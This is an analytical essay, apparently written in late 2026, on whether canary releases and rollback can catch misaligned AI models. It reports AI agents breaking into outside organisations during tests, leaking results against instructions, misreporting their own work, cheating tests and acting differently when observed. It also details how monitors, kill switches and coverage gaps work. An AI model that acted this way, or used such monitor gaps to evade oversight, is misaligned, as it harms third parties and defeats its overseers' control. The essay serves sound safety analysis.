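OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the best published case for this view. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did unwanted things that earlier tests had not shown. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole chain of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious trouble in the weeks that followed.

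That is a real success for limited release. OpenAI published the account on July 20, 2026, the same day it traced a break-in at another company to its own agents. To protect against a misaligned model in general, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. The misbehaviour appears during the canary.
2. Someone notices it and traces it to the model.
3. The damage is reversible.
4. The previous version is safer.
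5. The developer withdraws the model even when that is expensive.

If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 90% each, they would all hold about 59% of the time. These percentages are invented. A staged release can still do some good when one of the conditions fails.

### Does the misbehaviour appear during the canary?

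Real traffic is a better test than a laboratory in many ways, because users bring broken files, contradictory instructions and jobs that last for days. Serious misbehaviour can also be acted on without statistics, since one confirmed break-in is reason enough to withdraw a model.

That one case has to turn up, though. Suppose a new model does something seriously harmful in 1 session out of 10 million. The probability that a canary of 50,000 sessions contains at least one such event is:

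1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.5%

In 199 cases out of 200, the canary is clean and the company continues the rollout. At 100 million sessions a day, the model then causes ten such events daily. By the rule of three, a clean canary makes rates above 6 in 100,000 unlikely, but that limit is 600 times the true rate of 1 in 10 million.

If a model causes a harmful event once in 10 million sessions, a canary release needs 30 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company with 100 million sessions a day would reach that total in six days by sending 5% of its traffic to the new model, with about three harmful events expected in that time. At the same 5%, a company with a million sessions a day would need 600 days.

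Somebody also has to find the event among the other sessions. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of such events and wrongly flags 1 ordinary session in 10,000. Over the six days, it raises about 3,000 false alarms and two or three true ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 500 hours, which is manageable for a large company. After the full release, the monitor raises 10,000 false alarms and eight true ones a day, and checking them would occupy more than 200 people.

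These figures rest on the assumption that harmful sessions are spread evenly, but the best-documented case suggests they are not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, and agents that used an unusually large amount of reasoning drove most of the activity.

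A canary of ordinary chats may contain no session like that, so it could show no problems however long it ran. Teams can partly correct for this by including more long and difficult work in the first stage, while giving the model less access than it will have when customers use it later.

A harder problem is that a model might behave well only while it is watched. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The company built the tests with Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models. Special training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also warned that the models may have become better at recognising tests, in which case part of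 the improvement would not carry over to real use.

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI said that stronger models notice signs of an artificial test and adjust to what they think the developers expect, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). This doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In one recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about how tests work followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

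The finding favours canaries over laboratory tests, because canary traffic is real and contains fewer signs of a test. But developers also watch a model most closely during a canary. If a model misbehaved only when it judged that it was unobserved, a clean canary would be poor evidence about the months afterwards, even with a hundred times as much traffic. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming. The Hugging Face case does not contradict this, because the agents described what they were doing in reasoning that OpenAI could read afterwards.

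### Does anyone notice it and trace it to the model?

Monitoring has improved since the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, responders should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system increases the monitored work's computing use by an estimated 20%.

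The worst incidents of the year happened in tests that such monitors did not cover, and the developers learned of them late.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 20 | About 10 days from the start |
| An OpenAI agent enters the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | June | August | About two months |
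| Claude models break into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | Late July | Three months or more for the earliest |
| An OpenAI research model reaches an outside chatbot | September | During the run, from an alert | About 2.5 hours from the alert until a person stopped the run |

The Medicare dates are the least certain in the table. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists the Medicare break-in among several others but does not date it.

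The ten-day count for Hugging Face is generous, because an OpenAI team saw earlier signs in late May, when agents exchanged messages and reached the internet in tests that allowed neither. Counted from then, the gap is about eight weeks. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant these signs were, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

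Tracing the damage to the model was also difficult. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, over unusual activity in its systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn how far its agents had gone.

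A provider can't roll back a model in response to activity that no one has connected with it, and outsiders who see such activity sometimes cannot tell whose model caused it. Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI behaviour, found uncontrolled agents on the websites of two US federal departments and several states, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*. Part of that activity cannot be clearly linked to OpenAI.

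The table is also biased towards short gaps, because it includes only incidents that somebody has found. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July. In September it published six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 23 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

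OpenAI replies that its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face agents and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably true, but OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the replay shows only that they can detect a case that was used to improve them. The company itself says the next incident may look different.

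The September incident is a fairer test because it came after the improvements. Engineers had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued after the monitor raised an alert and a person acknowledged it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that this caused confusion over whether anyone should stop the run. Someone shut it down by hand after about two and a half hours.

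OpenAI then built a central switch for its research systems. The software that runs the model checks each job's number before producing more output, and stops if engineers have stopped that job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also ends if the switch itself fails. The alert and the decision take additional time, so with 30 minutes for each, an agent could still work for an hour. An hour would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which took days, but too slow for the package that Mythos 5 published, which was online for about an hour.

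### Is the damage reversible?

Switching back to an older model doesn't unsend emails, make leaked passwords secret again or retract published code. Most of the damage developers have disclosed so far was small or repairable, though. OpenAI says the July events affected no customer data or products. OpenAI's agents found developers' keys on the US Education Department's website but collected only public information.

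Some of what a model does before a rollback can't be undone. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites. Even if a company deletes such an image, it cannot know who has copied it.

A harmless leak shows how fast copies spread. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model also posted them on a public code site, as an entry in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing in the same contest. The leaked idea was only a better training method, but instructions for a weapon would have spread in the same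 way.

Rollback also requires engineers to keep control of the rollback tools. Ordinary software rarely tests this condition, because a crashing price service does not gain control of the servers that would replace it. The agents in July, however, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. The remedy worked, and there is no sign that the agents tried to prevent it. Still, a company that relies on rollback has to keep the rollback system out of the model's reach. Control Room does this, because it does not rely on a research job to carry out an instruction to stop.

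If a model's weights ever left the company, the developer could not recall the copies, just as if it had published them. OpenAI says it is tightening control over access to its weights.

### Is the previous version safer?

The older version's record of use gives more evidence about it than any canary gives about the new version. If the older version has handled 100 million sessions a day for three months, or about nine billion in total, a harm that occurs once in 10 million sessions has happened about 900 times. The company probably knows about that harm, even if nobody has fixed it.

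When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the older version was the better choice because it had been less deceptive in the same internal tests. Replacing GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI launched earlier that month, with an older model might not have been an improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. Testers gave agents the most difficult hacking tasks, placed tempting targets around them, and counted how often an agent went after the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none.

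OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards that protect its customers, so the 56% does not describe normal use. But if the company had found a new fault in Astra and gone back to Sol, it would have restored a model more inclined to break into systems. Anthropic would face the same problem if it went back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5. Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack, although the research model did most of the damage.

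One test can't settle which of two models is safer, and a different test could rank them the other way. A model could also get a perfect score just by becoming better at spotting planted targets. OpenAI supports its claim with other evidence, such as Astra's refusal of 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. But that figure measures resistance to dishonest users, not a model's own aims.

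Whether going back one version removes a fault depends on where the fault arose. The previous version probably lacks a fault that arose in the last round of training, but a fault in the base model may be present in every version built on it. Engadget reports that OpenAI will use the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6, and will look for the root of the problem and reward correct behaviour in training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* already describes safeguards in two later versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI evidently believes that it can train the deception out, which is plausible if the deception came from the later stages of training.

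A fault can also come from the way a company rewards its models during training. OpenAI found that a model increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the test environment over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the run then reinforced this behavior. Any other model trained on the same tasks with the same rewards could have learned the same habit, in which case rolling back to that model would not remove it.

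Some of the trouble came from the setup around the models. When OpenAI repeated the hacking tasks with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Restoring that harness and prompt would have helped far more than swapping the model's weights.

### Will the developer act when it is expensive?

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, which it said temporarily slowed its scaling. It held its largest planned training run until August 28. After the September incident it paused again, this time also stopping tests and internal use of its most capable models with tools. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*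 quotes its statement that work resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also expensive, and no law required it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the news came on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, just before OpenAI's developer conference.

These kinds of restraint were easier, however, because pausing training or cancelling a launch takes nothing away from people who already use a model. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol in service after the July attack, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5. Both could argue that their products have protections that the tests lacked, and OpenAI's figures support this. But neither company has yet shown that it would withdraw a popular model because of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic did withdraw Fable 5 in June, but on the orders of the US government.

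The pauses were also short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them. The September incident happened about three weeks after it restarted its largest run. The 11-day pause in September did produce evidence, because OpenAI used it to set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. It repaired the weaknesses they found and reported no easily exploitable route to the internet that would have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the repairs.

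Companies hesitate to withdraw a model partly because much of the damage from keeping it falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. Suppose that withdrawing a model after an alarm would cost the company $50 million, and that keeping it would do $1 billion of damage if the alarm is genuine. Counting everyone's losses, withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 5%. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, withdrawal is in its own interest only when that chance exceeds 50%. Early alarms rarely justify that much confidence.

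Promises made in advance could correct for this, but the trend is not encouraging. Since February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy has no longer included its pledge to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

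The reason for the change is serious. If one careful company stops and its rivals go on, less careful companies end up with the most advanced models. But the exception applies in a close race, and the AI industry is in one in 2026, so anyone relying on Anthropic's restraint has to rely on its judgment at the time.

OpenAI has made no lasting promise either. It said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that further pauses were possible. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described every decision about safety and alignment as a trade-off. That means a model's value could outweigh the safety concerns about it.

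### The model is at work before the canary begins

By the time customers first use a model in a public canary, it has been running for months. It has written code and used tools during training, taken tests that may include real hacking tools, and perhaps helped the developer's own staff. The Hugging Face attack arose from a test, and the main model behind it was never intended for release. The September incident happened during training. A canary among customers could not have revealed either incident, and rolling back the public version would not have stopped them.

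Internal use can be riskier than release to customers. Before July, OpenAI's customers had protections that its hacking tests did not, and the company believes those protections would have prevented the attack. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A lower bar for internal use makes sense for ordinary faults, because employees know the model is experimental. It makes less sense for a misaligned agent, because the internal copy often has fewer restrictions and works closer to the systems that train and store the company's models. Cancelling a launch does not reduce this risk unless the company also limits internal use.

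The argument from rollback focuses mainly on the release decision, but an earlier decision may have been the dangerous one. A team can address this by starting the staged rollout earlier. The first training run with tools becomes the smallest stage, followed by tests in isolated systems, use by a few employees, use by the whole company, and only then the public canary. Each stage needs its own monitor and a person who can stop the work. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model roughly followed this pattern, and the new monitoring rules cover all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

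METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents, for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate comes from the pilot earlier in 2026, so OpenAI may have closed some of the gap since. If the figure were still 75%, a quarter of the traffic would be unmonitored, and the 35-second switch would not help with that traffic because nobody would know there was something to stop.

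### Which kinds of misalignment a staged release can handle

A developer can accept all these objections and still release in steps, because every objection applies with more force to releasing to everybody at once. If a model turns out to be dangerous after reaching 5% of customers, the other 95% don't have it, and the people watching the canary have learned something about it. Stopping a model also helps when past damage can't be undone, since the agents in July would have done more damage if OpenAI had let them continue.

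How much a staged release protects depends on the way in which a model is misaligned.

| Kind of misalignment | Does a canary reveal it? | What a rollback does |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and easy to check, such as claiming to have finished work that it has not | Usually within hours | Removes it, if the older version does it less |
| A rare harmful act in ordinary sessions | Only with many millions of sessions and a good monitor | Prevents further acts, but leaves the damage |
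| Harmful acts only in long, difficult tasks or with wide access | Only if the canary includes such work | Prevents further acts, unless the older version does the same |
| Good behaviour only while someone is watching | Probably not | Nothing until other evidence exposes the model |

Canaries catch frequent faults in a model about as well as they catch the broken price service. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the most common deceptions were simple ones, such as a model pretending to have completed a task. If two versions differed as much as o3 did before and after its special training (13% against 0.4%), about 63 sessions with each would be enough to tell them apart by Lehr's rule. Even at 0.4%, a canary of 50,000 sessions would contain about 200 cases. Someone has to check whether the work was really done, but for code a program can often do that.

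The misreporting that helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra from release was of this kind. If internal tests had missed it, comparing the model's reports with its action log during a canary release would probably have caught it within a day. The case for limited release and the rollback that follows is therefore strong here.

Limits protect better than observation against rare acts and acts that depend on wide access. An agent that cannot send email during the first month cannot send a harmful email in that time, whether or not the canary would have revealed the risk. The developer can then grant one permission at a time and keep the earlier limits ready as feature flags. The limits make the model less useful for a while, which customers who want an agent to do their work will notice. They also protect only while they work, and the 2026 incidents are a reason to test them with agents that try to get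 out, as OpenAI did in September.

A longer canary adds little evidence about a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. Useful evidence has to come from other sources, such as what the model learned in training or whether its internal activity matches its stated reasons. In its December article, OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests, observation of real use and audits by other AI agents that look for bad behaviour, but notes that such audits do not show how often a problem occurs in practice.

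Outside organisations have also begun to investigate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements from November 2026 that give access to OpenAI's internal systems to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo will see training data, flagged behaviour and some unreleased OpenAI models. It will judge whether these models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The reports have not been published yet.
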